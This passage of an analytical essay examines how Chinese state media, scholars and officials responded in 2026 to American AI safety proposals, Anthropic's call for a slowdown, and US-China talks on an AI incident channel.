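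"Dominates" may be the Chinese newspaper's word. The blog gu-log (2026), which follows the structure of Anthropic's paper, says more mildly that a lead in chips and models gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second scenario, Chinese labs catch up through chips, overseas data centres and distillation, and authoritarian governments begin to shape the rules. In both scenarios, Anthropic treats a technical lead as a way to set the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same in April when he objected to any country but the United States setting the global standard. On this point, Yuyuan Tantian is largely right about what influential Americans want.

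American officials made China a much more modest proposal in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls. The countries would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, but an alert system wouldn't require China to treat any particular model as dangerous or to keep it off the market.

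The final premise, that China should reject a definition because American companies helped to write it, is mistaken because a rule's origin doesn't determine its effect. If an American lab wrote a good test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the test would protect people in Shanghai as well as in San Francisco. Chinese companies also helped to draft China's own safety standard for generative AI, and Beijing wants influence over other countries' rules too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States on global governance and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. A government in Africa or Latin America could use Yuyuan Tantian's reasoning to reject that organisation.

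### Two conditions and a concession

Yuyuan Tantian ends with two conditions for talks. The first is to separate real security threats from technological competition. It accuses Washington of calling Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open. It argues that if one American company can define danger, its competitors will always be labeled unsafe. It wants a scientific definition that both countries accept.

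The second condition is that the United States show its rules bind its own companies. Before asking China to restrict the release of models or disclose risks, it should investigate American firms, make them publish how and why they identify users, and have third parties audit them. The writers say substantive discussions can begin only after that.

In the first condition, the writers concede that capabilities which could really cause serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly limited" (可以共同测试、共同限制), so they don't regard every warning about frontier models as a pretext. Amodei had written in July that safety tests would have to be global to work, and the Chinese scientists who signed the London statement want countries to agree on capability thresholds. All of them could support a shared test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They would still disagree about chip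 controls, a dispute that no test of a model's capabilities could settle.

A joint definition is a reasonable demand but hard to meet. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and each country would have a reason to classify its own best model as safe. Testers would also need access to the models. American officials would be reluctant to give Chinese testers an unreleased Claude, and Chinese officials would presumably be just as reluctant to share an unreleased Chinese model. Each country could test its own models using an agreed method, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

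The conditions did not delay the dialogue. Xi visited less than four weeks later. Ambassador Xie Feng told Newsweek that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the visit, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned another round for November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

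American regulators did begin an investigation of the kind Yuyuan Tantian had demanded, but the news came after the visit. On September 30 several outlets reported that the Federal Trade Commission was examining the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and CGTN's *US regulator probes Anthropic and OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) relayed the reports the next day. The conditions were probably a bargaining position, although Beijing could say that a first dialogue and an incident channel aren't yet the "substantive" discussions the writers had in mind.

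### The September slowdown call

On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that leading labs must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Two days later, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's claim that Amodei's real purpose was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development".

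The Global Times then published several longer articles. In one of them, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) points out that Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese labs. This is the best part of the newspaper's case, because a slowdown alone would help China, while Amodei's whole package might preserve American dominance. To take invented numbers, if American labs are ten months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese labs carry on as before, the lead falls to four months. If chip controls also halve the speed of the Chinese labs, the lead stays at ten months.

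Qi's main argument is less convincing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that officials who refuse to slow down want to uphold American hegemony, and that companies which call for a slowdown want to stop competitors from catching up. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, no American position on AI safety could be evidence against the theory. Officials and companies did disagree about slowing down, and President Trump treated American dominance as a reason to dismiss safety warnings rather than to make them. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that Trump, when asked about slowing down, said he wanted to keep the American lead and likened critics of AI to "very negative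 forces".

The researcher Li Yong told Qi that tech companies and politicians both see competition in AI as the key to whether American global hegemony can continue. He also called the companies' talk of a slowdown a "packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests" and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced a decisive lead. Qi and Yuyuan Tantian both cite Stanford University's estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to about 2.7 percent, and Yuyuan Tantian adds a report that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on their cloud services. Cheap substitutes do give Anthropic a reason to want rivals to slow down, but they also make it riskier for Anthropic to slow down first.

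Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published on September 18, makes the capture argument most plainly. Its reporters found an "ulterior motive - maintaining market dominance" behind the executives' concern for safety, citing the same companies' faster computing purchases, new models, share sales and work on rules. This shows a gap between words and actions, but Amodei argued that the leading labs should slow down together, and a company that believes this may keep up its pace until the others agree. Although the newspaper attacked the executives' motives, it accepted that AI is dangerous. The reporters agreed that legitimate safety concerns need global discussion, and four days earlier Chen Qingrui's article had insisted that no "winner" of an AI race could escape the risks.

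These articles appeared in the newspaper's English edition, so they are better evidence of what Chinese state media tell foreigners than of what people in China read. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quickly republished Qi's article in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), on the day Xi arrived at the White House.

### What the government itself said

The foreign ministry was more careful. On September 14 its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity, and that spreading "various threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition served nobody's interests. It is unclear which threat he meant. The reporter's question, as given by Sputnik's Chinese service, mentioned both the calls for a slowdown and the idea that Chinese strength in AI could endanger American national security, so Guo could have been rejecting talk of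 a Chinese threat without dismissing the dangers of AI.

News reports resolved the ambiguity in different ways. Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) refers in its headline to spreading "AI threat narratives", while another version of Xinhua's report says the question was about the slowdown. Qi's English article translates the same phrase as "fear-mongering", the word Sacks had used against Anthropic a year earlier. This makes Guo sound much closer to the American capture argument than he did in Chinese.

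People's Daily Online had come close to that argument in June. In its article *AI for good* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said that American lobby groups were smearing Chinese AI partly to protect American firms' market share. His example was an influencer campaign by the group Build American AI, which presented Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy and jobs. Lu was accusing companies of profiting from fear of China, whereas the capture argument accuses them of profiting from fear of AI. Another scholar in the article, Li Yan, accused Americans of overstretching the concept of national security to justify containing China.

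China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) was milder. It called the executives' agreement on pacing a rare display of unity and said the question was how to develop and govern AI effectively. A week later, Ambassador Xie told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes".

| Text, 2026 | Status | Companies use safety for profit | Safety or security talk serves US dominance |
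|---|---|---|---|
| People's Daily Online, June 25 | Website of the party's newspaper, quoting scholars | Says attacks on Chinese AI protect US firms | Yes |
| Yuyuan Tantian, August 30 | State broadcaster's social media account | Yes, but considers Anthropic sincere | Yes |
| Guo Jiakun, September 14 | Government | Not mentioned | Criticises "threat narratives" without naming a country |
| Qi, September 16 | State-owned newspaper | Yes | Yes |
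| Global Times investigation, September 18 | State-owned newspaper | Yes | Links it to competition with China |
| Xie Feng, September 30 | Government | Not in the reported remarks | Warns against an "iron curtain" around AI |

Chinese state media make the capture argument in commentary, but no known statement by the Chinese government does. Commentary commits the government to much less than an official statement would. The Commerce Ministry used the language of hegemony in July, but it was referring to American accusations of distillation and the threat of sanctions.

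Officials have a good reason to leave this argument to the commentators. Xi himself has warned about loss of control, so a spokesperson who called such fears a sales technique would undercut both him and the dialogue he had just agreed to. In DigiChina's collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls his July speech the first known time he applied the phrase "loss of control" specifically to AI. She is not sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by it, because Chinese leaders also use "control" for political control and for reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes the safety of the underlying models more seriously now that Chinese models are close to the frontier.

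The ministry was also surprisingly relaxed about American terminology. On September 26, a reporter asked about Washington's use of "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to describe the results of Xi's visit. According to CCTV News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson said that China respected the American wording. Stan reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, but the spokesperson kept saying "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). Accepting another country's name for a technology is very different from accepting its list of dangerous models, but a government determined to contest every American definition could have objected to the name.

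On September 28, Guo said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States about AI, as CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026) reported. The next day, American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, but Chinese reactions to it are hard to find.

### The November training delay

Chinese coverage of Anthropic was much less hostile by the end of the year. On November 11, CGTN's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026) reported the company's new models and coming share sale as ordinary business news. Ten weeks earlier, another of the state broadcaster's outlets had called Anthropic a monster of America's making.

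On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. ABC News reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

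Ma Jihua had predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down", but Anthropic had now slowed down slightly. The delay is some evidence that the September essay was more than a way to hold others back, because no rival had to stop in return. Anthropic also gave up little compared with what Amodei wanted from the industry. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company could recover some of the lost time.

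Two neutral Chinese business reports appeared within hours. In *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, a short item for Yicai, 樊 (2026) reported the decision in the context of the Democrats' return to control of Congress. 樊 did not conclude that Anthropic was preparing for a friendlier legislature, though some readers may have taken the context as a hint of that.

凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026) ("Anthropic delays training of its next AI model to January and calls for laws to limit AI self-improvement") relays a TechCrunch report. Amodei wanted a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI thought neither period was long enough. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied to limit the government's power to intervene,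 and a spokesperson replied that the company's position on regulating before harm occurs had changed in recent years.

The Phoenix report therefore repeated doubts about Anthropic's consistency from people who wanted stricter rules, but made neither the capture argument nor the hegemony argument. It also said METR had found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier pace over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI for research. According to the report, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered important, citing commercial sensitivity. These details support Yuyuan Tantian's demand for outside audits better than anything in its essay about Claude Code.

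Some of China's leading AI scientists rejected the slowdown outright. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report on a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said there that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Zeng Yi had argued in February that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety first. Their disagreement is about how much risk China should accept, and it does not depend on Anthropic's lobbying.
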